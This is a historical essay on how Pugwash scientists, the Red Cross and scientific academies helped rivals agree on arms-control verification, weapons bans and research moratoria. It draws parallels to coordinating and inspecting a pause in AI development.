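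But Eaton also boasted to newspapers about the conferences and his friendship with Khrushchev, and the American members feared looking like his puppets. They held a conference without him at Baden, near Vienna, in 1959, but it was badly organised, and they returned to his lodge that same summer. In October 1960 the three Americans on the committee announced in print that he would no longer pay for anything. The scientists lost some of their reputation for neutrality by taking Eaton's money, even though he made nothing from the arms race.

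### Sealed boxes and the test ban

By 1962 the talks on banning nuclear tests had been stuck for years on how to detect cheating. According to ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, the United States and Britain insisted on inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to rely on instruments outside a country's borders. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the Soviet government offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer, complaining that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

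The technical difficulty was with underground tests. A small underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and scientists using instruments thousands of miles away could not always tell the two apart. Each year a number of tremors went unidentified, and any of them might have been a bomb.

At a Pugwash conference in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way round this that soon became known as the "black box", an automatic seismic station inside the country under suspicion. In March 1963 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the wartime bomb project, described unmanned stations in earthquake zones, with sealed recording equipment under some form of outside control. A station close to a tremor records signals too weak to reach a distant one, the seal guards against tampering, and no foreigners need to live on the site.

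Some invented numbers show why this could have helped. Suppose distant instruments record 60 unidentified tremors a year on Soviet soil, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors may visit three of them at random. They have a 5% chance of visiting the site of the test. If the boxes identify 45 of the others as earthquakes, only 15 unidentified tremors remain, and three visits have a 20% chance of including the test. Without the boxes, inspectors would need 12 visits to have the same chance. The proposal therefore offered the West a better chance of detecting a test with each inspection, and it offered the Soviet Union a way to admit fewer foreign inspectors.

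Both sides took an interest. In November 1962 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told parliament that the boxes had limitations, but that any idea that might narrow the gap with the Soviet Union deserved careful consideration (Hansard, 1962). The Soviet government soon proposed placing three boxes on its own territory and giving international staff access to them. A British minister replied that the boxes could not identify every tremor, so some inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 19 December 1962).

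Early in 1963 the Soviet Union again offered three inspections a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the United States lowered its demand from between ten and twelve inspections to seven, and that the talks then stopped because the Soviet Union would not go above three.

The governments avoided the detection problem by limiting the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth traces the treaty's exemption for underground explosions to the failure to agree in 1959 on how to detect small ones.

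The black boxes therefore contributed little to the treaty the governments signed, since it did not cover the tests they were meant to detect. They did help the Soviet government accept the idea of Western instruments on its soil, about a year after its complaint about spies. They also narrowed the dispute to the number of inspections. In his commentary in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista points out that scientists never agreed on how many inspections would reliably prevent cheating. Science could not settle the question because the answer depended on how much risk of cheating a government would accept, and so on how much it wanted a ban.

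### The argument against missile defences

The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger on missile defences, which shoot down incoming missiles. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued in a paper that these defences would worsen the arms race. Soviet leaders in the early 1960s thought them harmless, as most people would.

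Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and each has enough interceptors to stop 100. If one strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the other's missiles, the other can fire back only 100, and the attacker's interceptors may stop them all. The attacked country's interceptors can stop only 100 of up to 1,000 incoming missiles. Interceptors therefore help the attacker far more than the victim, which gives each country a reason to fire first in a crisis. In calmer times, a government that sees its rival building interceptors will add missiles until enough of them can get through, so both countries spend more without becoming safer.

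A government that accepts this reasoning will see less to gain from building defences while the other side holds back, because the other side will build extra missiles in reply. The argument could therefore turn what looked like a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

The argument did not persuade the Soviet leadership quickly. In June 1967, more than three years after Udaipur, President Johnson met the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro in New Jersey, and the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained why both countries should limit their defences. Kosygin angrily rejected the idea. He thought defensive weapons saved lives and that the two countries should instead limit the weapons that killed people.

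Six months later the scientists tried again. *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the confidential record of a meeting in Moscow from 28 to 30 December under the auspices of Pugwash, shows that the Americans arrived with a proposed agenda and then accepted a Soviet one. One of the active Soviet participants, the radio and radar expert Aleksandr Shchukin, later joined the official Soviet delegation when the two governments opened arms talks in 1969. Those talks produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each. Each side checked the other with its own satellites. The only penalty for breaking the treaty was that the other side could leave it, and it lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

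### Did Pugwash change Soviet policy?

*Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista's history of contacts between Soviet and American scientists from Khrushchev's time onwards, argues that these contacts affected Soviet policy on arms control. Evangelista interviewed Soviet scientists and officials and worked in the Moscow archives, where he found an assessment of Pugwash's influence drafted in 1972 by its Soviet members, who had good reason to rate it highly. The book's reviewer in *Physics Today* found the case powerful, all the more because officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs.

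One objection is that the Soviet delegates were not free. Pugwash often said that its participants represented only themselves, but Kraft and Sachse write that national loyalties "proved impossible to relinquish" at its meetings. Attendance also depended on governments. The Soviet foreign ministry at first preferred organisations more openly friendly to communism. Soviet scientists took part in Pugwash because Khrushchev overruled the ministry, after the physicist Leo Szilard had argued the case to him in person and by letter. China stopped sending scientists after 1960 and did not resume until 1985. In 1962, NATO countries' travel restrictions kept East Germans away from a conference in London.

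American delegates felt pressure too. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused to have President Johnson send the conference the customary presidential greeting. The physicist Bernard Feld took this as a warning. He wrote that he had been more of an "establishment" man than usual at the next conference, because many people in Washington regarded it as a test.

State control weakens the claim that Pugwash was independent, but it does not show that Pugwash had no effect. The Soviet authorities would read reports from scientists they trusted enough to send abroad. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds more broadly that foreign and Soviet advocates of disarmament had considerable success on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. After 1989, when Soviet controls loosened, they could campaign much more freely but were less able to get their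 policies adopted, because it was no longer enough to convince a few people at the top of a centralised state.

A more serious objection is that both governments had their own reasons to limit missile defences, because the systems were expensive and did not work well. By 1969 the United States was also planning to deploy one, and Soviet planners could expect American technology to outperform theirs. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study that tests Evangelista's account, suggests that the discussions, if they had any effect, made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose broad limits, but that they were probably not necessary for the treaty, since ordinary bargaining might have produced the same result. Kubbig (1998) calls the scientists icebreakers, but also finds evidence of their limits.

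The dispute is hard to settle because Pugwash worked so much by word of mouth. Its discretion made people willing to talk, but it left historians few documents that could prove who persuaded whom. Pugwash's own claims do not help much. In a newsletter, Pugwash (1964) claimed there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet disarmament proposal of 1962. The only evidence it offered was that ideas at its conferences closely matched those at the official talks, which would also be true if Soviet delegates had been trying out proposals their government was already considering.

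The direction of influence is clearer on missile defence, because the argument for limits was American, and Soviet leaders rejected it in 1967 but signed a treaty consistent with it five years later. Pugwash most likely taught the argument to a few well-placed Soviet experts before their government had any use for it. When cost and American technology gave the government a reason to change its mind, it already had advisers who could explain why limits made sense.

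### The channel to Hanoi

In 1967 a Pugwash connection nearly led to peace talks in the Vietnam War. Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist, served on Pugwash's Continuing Committee. His friend Raymond Aubrac worked for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and had once hosted Ho Chi Minh, by then the president of North Vietnam, at his house. In June the two friends offered to act as go-betweens. Kissinger, who knew Marcovich through Pugwash and advised the American government part-time, became their contact. Marcovich and Aubrac went to Hanoi in July. The State Department gave the channel the code name Pennsylvania.

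Kissinger met them again on 17 and 18 August with a new offer. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the United States would stop bombing North Vietnam if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions" and if the North would "not take advantage" of the halt. The Frenchmen agreed to take the message but thought that the word "if" in the second condition would put Hanoi off. Their comment on the wording was more useful than simply delivering the message would have been.

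They never delivered the message in Hanoi, because North Vietnam refused to let them into the city during a week of heavy American bombing. They passed the offer to North Vietnam's representative in Paris instead. The United States briefly held off bombing around Hanoi, but North Vietnam objected to the threats and conditions and rejected the offer in September. Johnson made much the same offer publicly in a speech at San Antonio at the end of that month, and the channel closed in October.

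*Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, describes the diplomacy of that period as a "quiet backdrop" to fighting that both sides were stepping up. It also finds that the American terms softened during 1967. By the end of the year, Washington accepted that the war in the South might continue at about the same level during talks, so the channel carried a real concession. It would be hard to find better messengers than two men known to Kissinger and Ho Chi Minh respectively, but they could not make either government stop fighting before it was ready.

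### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The idea of foreign instruments on Soviet soil came back in the 1980s. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed to keep testing and could not check Soviet compliance well enough.

That October the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and adviser to Gorbachev, met the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen. Velikhov said the Soviet Union would let a foreign group set up seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, recalls this as an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy. Cochran was already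 promoting a plan for seismic stations around both countries' test sites. In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel brought the interested scientists together in Moscow.

The NRDC and the Academy signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. The purpose, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to show that "verification is not an obstacle" to a halt in testing or a ban. A second aim was to improve estimates of the size of Soviet explosions, which an earlier treaty limited to 150 kilotons.

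In late June the Soviet leadership formally backed the agreement. It told the foreign ministry to inform the Americans, ordered the Academy to assemble a team, and put Velikhov in charge. Seismologists from three American universities had the first station running on 9 July, six weeks after the signing. The Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* reported that the stations would be within 125 miles of the test site. It quoted one scientist who had a "strong suspicion" that the Soviets had reasons other than science, but who thought the experiments were worth doing anyway.

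A seismometer picks up two main kinds of wave from an explosion or an earthquake, a faster one that squeezes the rock and a slower one that shakes it from side to side. The gap between their arrivals grows by roughly one second for every eight kilometres travelled, so the distance to the source can be calculated from the gap at each station. The distances from three stations give its location. Being close helps most with small explosions, because rock absorbs high-frequency waves over long distances. According to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, Thomas Cochran said in July 1986 that the equipment could detect even very small explosions.

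*Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that the team was pleased with its early data, although the Soviet Union was not testing nuclear weapons at the time. Records of earthquakes and background noise showed how well the local rock carried signals, and therefore how small a nuclear test the stations could detect. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions in the region to try out the stations directly.

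Washington gave the project little help. Velikhov told reporters that it was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed to take part. The administration preferred another method, in which a team lowers a cable into the ground beside the bomb and measures how fast the shock wave crushes the cable. This gives a good estimate of an explosion's size, but only at a test that both sides have agreed to measure. It cannot detect secret tests, so it suited a government that wanted to limit tests rather than ban them. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada area only if they attended an official demonstration of this method, and this condition delayed the American half of the exchange.

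*The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018), a Russian history of the project, describes the unreliability of monitoring as both a cause of distrust and a pretext for delay. The seismometers could ease the distrust and made the pretext harder to use. The paper's conclusion that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot is only half true. The scientists had the plan, the instruments and the trust of colleagues on the other side, and they moved faster than diplomats would have. But they could not have got a single seismometer into a closed military region of Kazakhstan unless Gorbachev had wanted one there. The idea of sealed stations had been available since 1962, and for more than twenty years no Soviet leader had acted on it at the test site.

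In February 1987, the Soviet Union gave up waiting for the United States to join its halt in testing and resumed its own tests. The Soviet authorities had the American instruments switched off during the explosions. The stations had shown that a Soviet halt could be checked, but the permission to run them gave the scientists no right to keep monitoring once the Soviet government no longer wanted to show restraint.

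Official verification followed soon afterwards, partly on American terms. In August and September 1988 each government let the other's experts measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, using both the cable method and seismometers. In 1989 Cochran and Velikhov worked together again, this time on detecting a nuclear warhead aboard a Soviet warship. In 1990 the two governments wrote both the cable method and seismic measurement into the rules for checking the 150-kiloton limit, including the use of seismic stations on each other's territory. The treaty that set the limit came into force that year, 16 years after it was signed. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests provided for a worldwide network of seismic stations, which operates today although the treaty has never come into force.

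## The Red Cross: ship inspection in 1962 and campaigns to ban weapons

Warring parties let the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visit prisoners and bring aid across front lines because they believe it is neutral, which its own rules define as taking no side in the fighting or in political disputes. In the autumn of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to rely on that neutrality by having the ICRC check ships bound for Cuba for weapons. The inspections never took place, but the agreement was a rare case of rivals accepting a moral institution as an inspector.

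### How the Red Cross became the inspector

During the missile crisis that October, President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba to keep more Soviet missiles from arriving. U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations, asked both sides to hold off on military action for two to three weeks. The Americans would suspend the blockade only if someone made sure ships reaching Cuba carried no arms.

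The ICRC had already offered to help. On the evening of 25 October, in the same week as John XXIII's public appeal for peace, one of its senior officials visited the UN's Geneva office to say that the ICRC's president, Léopold Boissier, wanted to help Secretary-General U Thant in any way he could. The next day U Thant mentioned the Red Cross to the Soviet ambassador as a possible inspector. Western newspapers later claimed that Khrushchev had demanded Red Cross inspectors so that the inspections would look like a humanitarian operation. Fischer (2001), in *The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis*, used UN, American and Soviet documents to show that U Thant made the proposal and that Boissier had probably given him the idea.

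On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The United States still wanted to be sure that no new ones would arrive once it lifted the blockade, so U Thant offered the Soviet government three options for inspection. The sources disagree about what they were. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, reported in *Telegram 1703 from USUN, November 9* (1962) that the inspectors could be the UN itself, neutral ambassadors in Cuba or the ICRC, but his version had passed through several people. Fischer relies on a Soviet negotiator's record of the conversation itself, in which the options were American ships, certain neutral countries, or an arrangement that shared the work with the ICRC. In both versions, the Soviet government accepted the Red Cross.

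Washington agreed too, provided that all the inspectors were Swiss, but said its planes would keep flying over Cuba until somebody could inspect the missile sites on the ground. Both governments had reason to like the plan. Soviet captains would open their holds to the Red Cross instead of the American navy, and the United States could lift the blockade without letting cargoes through unchecked.

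### Conditions, and a mission to New York

Boissier agreed in principle on 29 October, provided that all three governments, including Cuba's, made a formal request and the ICRC's governing committee approved.

The early plan put the inspectors in Cuban harbours. It needed about 30 of them, six for each of five ports, according to *Cable from Swiss observer at the United Nations (Thalmann)* (1962). But Fidel Castro was furious that Khrushchev had settled the crisis without consulting him, and refused to have inspectors in his ports. He told U Thant that what the Soviet Union allowed on the high seas was its own business, so the inspections would have to take place at sea.

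The committee debated the request on 31 October and 1 November. Some members wanted nothing to do with it. The majority decided that, once the three governments had asked, Paul Ruegger, a Swiss ambassador and former president of the ICRC, would go to New York to settle the terms. He met U Thant on 6 November and proposed the following:

- The United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba all consent.
- The ICRC recruits the inspectors, but they work under the supervision of the UN, which consults the ICRC before giving instructions.
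- The teams are stationed on neutral ships.
- Inspectors who are prevented from doing their work report this to UN headquarters.

Under these terms the ICRC would supply inspectors whom both sides trusted, but it would not be directly responsible for the inspections. The UN would have to deal with whatever the inspectors found. U Thant broadly agreed. When Ruegger saw the American delegates the next day, they gave him a list of Swedish ships that the ICRC could charter.

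The Soviet delegates were less encouraging. They considered the blockade illegal and saw the inspections purely as a replacement for it. They said there would be nothing to replace once the missiles had left Cuba, and they expected to remove the last of them by 10 November. Ruegger answered that he needed "a good week" to get his inspectors working. Even if every government had approved the plan that afternoon, the first inspection would have taken place around 14 November, four days after the Soviet Union wanted the operation to end.

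By 9 November Ruegger had Cuba's consent and a draft agreement with the UN. He told the Americans that preparation would take about a week, perhaps slightly less, from the day of approval. A Soviet diplomat had not flatly refused to extend the operation but thought a change of position unlikely. Ruegger flew home the next day.

The two governments disagreed about the purpose of the inspections. The Soviet Union wanted a face-saving way to end the blockade, so a few days of inspections would be enough. The United States wanted to know that the missiles were not coming back, which would have taken much longer. Both governments accepted the ICRC as inspector without settling this disagreement, which made the plan look further advanced than it was.

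### What the two powers did instead

While Ruegger was negotiating, the Americans and Soviets found a quicker way to check that the missiles were leaving. Soviet ships carried the missiles on deck, and crews uncovered them so that American ships could come alongside to count and photograph them. The first check took place on 7 November, when Ruegger was still explaining why he needed a week. The two governments had briefly considered giving the ICRC this job too, but they never asked it.

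The remaining task was inspecting incoming ships, and the United States did not need the Red Cross for that either. Stevenson commented on 9 November that the blockade allowed "such inspection as we deem necessary". The blockade stayed in place until 20 November, by which time the Soviet Union had also agreed to remove its bombers from Cuba. American planes kept photographing the island afterwards.

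Fischer concludes that Ruegger's mission had little influence on how the crisis ended, which seems right. The ICRC had everyone's consent, usually the hardest thing for a neutral inspector to get, but a navy that was already there did the job instead. AI developers would have more need of an outside inspector, but they would also face a longer delay. Training an inspector to read a data centre's records takes longer than putting 30 Swiss inspectors on a chartered boat, and a pause of a few months could be half over before inspections began. Before the pause starts, the parties would have to choose the inspector and agree how long it stays.

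### Was it a job for the Red Cross?

The ICRC's supporters could cite the Red Cross's Fundamental Principles, which its council had adopted the year before. The principle of humanity covers promoting cooperation and lasting peace among peoples as well as relieving suffering in war. Boissier and his colleagues reasoned that preventing a nuclear war was the greatest service to humanity they could offer. André François-Poncet, the head of the French Red Cross, wanted to go further and suggested a fifth Geneva Convention that would put the ICRC in charge of monitoring a nuclear test ban. The Pugwash scientists were hoping to solve the same monitoring problem with sealed boxes.

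The Swiss foreign minister was uneasy about the idea, and Willy Bretscher, a member of the Swiss parliament, argued against it in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. He wrote that the task was political and belonged to the UN, and that neutral countries could carry it out. He warned that by taking part, the ICRC would endanger the neutrality that its work for war victims depended on.

Bretscher had a point. If a Red Cross inspector had found a missile in a ship's hold, the report could have restarted the crisis, and the Soviet government might well have called the ICRC an arm of American intelligence. Inspection also clashes with the way the ICRC usually works, because an arms inspector has to tell the other side about violations. When ICRC delegates find that a government is mistreating prisoners, they normally raise it privately with that government, which is a large part of why governments let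 them in.

On the other hand, the ICRC could hardly have protected anyone after a nuclear war. Its neutrality was valuable in October 1962 because the ICRC had not risked it in smaller disputes, and this emergency was serious enough to justify the risk. Ruegger's terms would also have kept the ICRC at some distance from any accusation.

The organisation itself came down somewhere in between. In the ICRC's *Annual Report of the International Committee* (1963), it described the mission as "outside its traditional humanitarian activity" but took the request as a striking sign of its moral authority. The disagreement inside the committee continued, and it led to a new doctrine. In future the ICRC would lend its good offices in such a crisis only if:

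- there was a danger of nuclear war,
- the UN declared itself unable to act,
- the mission could be effective and fitted Red Cross principles, and
- every party concerned accepted the ICRC's conditions.

A slowdown among AI companies could meet the first of these tests only if the ICRC decided to treat advanced AI as a comparable danger, and the last only if the developers asked for help together.

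### Poison gas and blinding lasers

The ICRC has never waited for a joint request before telling governments what weapons to give up. On 6 February 1918 it publicly appealed to the countries fighting the First World War to stop using poison gas. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 had already banned shells designed to spread such gases, but Germany released chlorine on a large scale near Ypres in April 1915, and Britain and France soon retaliated with gas. By the time of the appeal, every major army in Europe had gas. Governments blamed one another, and their armies used gas until the end of the war. An army that stopped on its own would have gone on being gassed, and the ICRC could not guarantee that the enemy would stop too.

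Seven years later, governments agreed to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The ICRC had continued its campaign after the armistice and helped to keep the subject under discussion. It is hard to say how much the campaign mattered, since millions of people had already seen what gas did.

The Protocol did not ban making or storing gas, it had no inspectors, and many countries joined but reserved the right to use gas if an enemy used it first. Italy, which had ratified the Protocol, used mustard gas in the 1930s against Ethiopia, which could not retaliate with gas. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held large stocks but did not use them against each other. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to restrain them, though the treaty gave them an agreed limit to observe.

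The campaign against blinding lasers went much better. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC brought together military officers, lawyers, engineers and eye specialists to study lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and the technology for a blinding weapon existed, but no army had deployed one widely. The experts gave governments a medical argument as well as a legal one. Doctors can do almost nothing for a retina burned by a laser, so the weapon does lasting harm far beyond what is needed to stop a soldier from fighting.

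The United States resisted a ban for years, then changed its policy in September 1995. The next month a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Range-finders and targeting lasers stayed legal, even if they might blind someone by accident. This ban has no inspectors either, but it has held, most likely because armies gave up little by accepting it. They had other ways to disable an enemy, and no government wanted large numbers of its own soldiers blinded. The situation was much closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, the two games described at the start.

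The same Vienna meeting failed to agree on landmines. The ICRC was also campaigning against mines, but armies had relied on them for decades. Governments that wanted a complete ban left that forum and wrote their own treaty in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared Russia, which had never given up its mines. A ban that leaves out the main rivals can last for many years and still lose members when one of those rivals becomes a threat.

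### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked for a ban on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people, and for limits on the rest. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly called on governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

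Many governments were in favour, and on 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). But such votes are not binding. The military powers were discussing actual rules within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which governments had added the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states began a review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

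Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair part of the conference suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and both Guterres and Pope Leo supported it. Midway through the week, 98 countries favoured a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition that campaigns for the treaty, but news agencies also put the figure at around 100.

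That would have been enough under most voting rules, since the 98 made up 77% of the CCW if all of them were members. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out that any deal was therefore likely to rest on a low common denominator.

Russia used the rule from the first morning, holding up the conference by objecting to the agenda. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats had expected Russia to challenge the custom of letting observer organisations speak. The dispute was mainly about the European Union, but the ICRC also attends these meetings as an observer, and its right to speak there depends on the governments it is trying to persuade. The United States then proposed five years of discussions on voluntary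 guidelines.

The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his tone is not neutral, but the news agencies' reports support the main points. The text that the conference was discussing changed like this:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
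- By Thursday evening every important part of it was in square brackets, which mark words that somebody disputes.
- On Friday a new draft called for a "framework protocol" that would mostly spell out existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what that was.
- During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
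- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia had objected to those words. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The United States had helped weaken the text earlier in the week, but because Russia was still objecting at the end, it is unknown whether Washington would have blocked the stronger version alone. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

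The experts therefore have until 2028 to work on an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, still called this a significant step forward because governments had agreed to begin drafting. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) sets the ministry's statement beside a much gloomier news report. The gloomier reading is more convincing, because although drafting may produce useful text, any government that dislikes it in 2028 can block it in the same way. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On 24 November Spoljaric took the case to the UN Security Council in a statement, which the ICRC (2026) published under a title calling for limits of human control in war.

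The consensus rule is only part of the explanation, because governments banned blinding lasers under the same rule. By 1995 the big powers had decided they could do without those lasers, but they have not decided that about autonomous weapons. Drones are already killing large numbers of people in Ukraine and Sudan. A human still controls most of them, but an army whose drones could keep attacking after the enemy jammed their radio link would have a real advantage. A ban would also be hard to check, because the same drone may be able to fly with or without a human in control, depending on its software.

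If each AI developer would pause only when all the others did, they would be following the consensus rule without having written it down. Requiring everyone to join protects careful companies from being overtaken, but it also lets a single unwilling company prevent the pause.

### Inspector and advocate

In 1962 the two rivals had already agreed on what the Soviet Union would give up, and they needed someone both trusted to inspect the ships, so the ICRC did not have to persuade anybody that missiles in Cuba were wrong. In Geneva in 2026, however, it was telling governments to give up something that several of them wanted to keep. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies was "a moral red line that we cannot cross". Someone who believes that can't easily offer Russia and the United States a compromise, as a mediator would have to.

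The two roles also give the institution different kinds of power. An inspector can work aboard a ship only as long as both rivals consent. An advocate needs no one's permission and can campaign for decades, as the ICRC did against gas, but governments are free to ignore it.

The same body can campaign against weapons and act as a neutral intermediary, at least at different times. In April 1950 the ICRC asked governments to agree on a ban on atomic weapons, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union accepted on those terms. In 1962 both were still willing to let it inspect ships for nuclear missiles. It helped that the ICRC had made the same request of every country and had not accused either of the two. Today it works with Russia and Ukraine on behalf of prisoners of war while campaigning for a treaty that Russia blocks.

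The ICRC would find it harder to be both inspector and campaigner on the same issue at the same time. If it had spent years demanding a pause in AI development and then reported that a company was breaking one, the company would say that the ICRC had always wanted to stop it. Campaigning for a pause could also make the ICRC seem less neutral. The ban on blinding lasers required roughly the same sacrifice from every army, but a pause in AI development keeps companies in their current order, so the company in second place may see a call for a general pause as support for the leader.

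Governments solved this for chemical weapons by dividing the work. The treaty that banned producing and storing these weapons came into force in 1997 and set up a separate organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors and laboratories. The ICRC, which had been calling for a ban since 1918, does not run the inspections. The same division could work for AI, with a moral institution arguing for restraint and technical specialists, such as the outside evaluators some companies have begun to admit, checking whether the companies keep to it.

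## Scientific academies and research moratoria: recombinant DNA and edited embryos

Researchers also compete, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did. In December 2015 American, British and Chinese academies held a summit whose organisers said that no one should start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, but a scientist in China did so within three years.

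### The letter of July 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. By 1973 they could cut a piece of DNA from one species, splice it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply) and grow it in the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, so an altered one might spread from a laboratory worker to other people.

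The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how this worry reached the academy. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working with genes from a virus that can cause tumours. His colleague Robert Pollack worried about what would happen if the genes got into *E. coli*, and Berg held off because he could not be sure his own staff were safe. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others spliced a gene for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the academy to look into the hazards, and its president turned to Berg.

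In the resulting letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they do not already carry, or new combinations of resistance that do not exist in nature
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria

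The committee asked colleagues only to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA. The halt would last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to contain them. The committee also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. In the letter, the scientists admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

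### Why the competitors complied

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the halt as universally observed. Nobody inspected any laboratories, and the academy could not have punished anyone.

The scientists who called for the moratorium had the most to lose from it. Cohen and Boyer, who had invented the method, both signed the call, so the leaders of the field were postponing their own experiments. They also supplied other laboratories with some of the materials the work required. A leader who persuades everyone to stop keeps the lead, and in 2026 Anthropic was suspected of seeking that advantage. But this halt covered only two kinds of experiment for a matter of months, and laboratories could do other work in the meantime.

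Scientists also had little to gain from secretly breaking a moratorium, because they get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing would have revealed the violation. Detection was therefore close to certain without an inspector, and disapproval from colleagues, who also review grants and papers, was probably a sufficient penalty. An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a secret model by using it in-house to build the next one.

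Any danger would have affected the researchers first. A biochemist who believed that a spliced tumour gene might infect people had little reason to race a rival to do the experiment, so the situation was closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

### From a halt to graded containment

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 scientists met there for four days, with several lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to end the halt and on what terms.

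They concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume, with safeguards that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels:

| Level of risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
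| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

Splicing DNA between bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the first level. Animal virus DNA, which the 1974 letter had put off limits, was now allowed at the third level. The few experiments that remained off limits involved DNA from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

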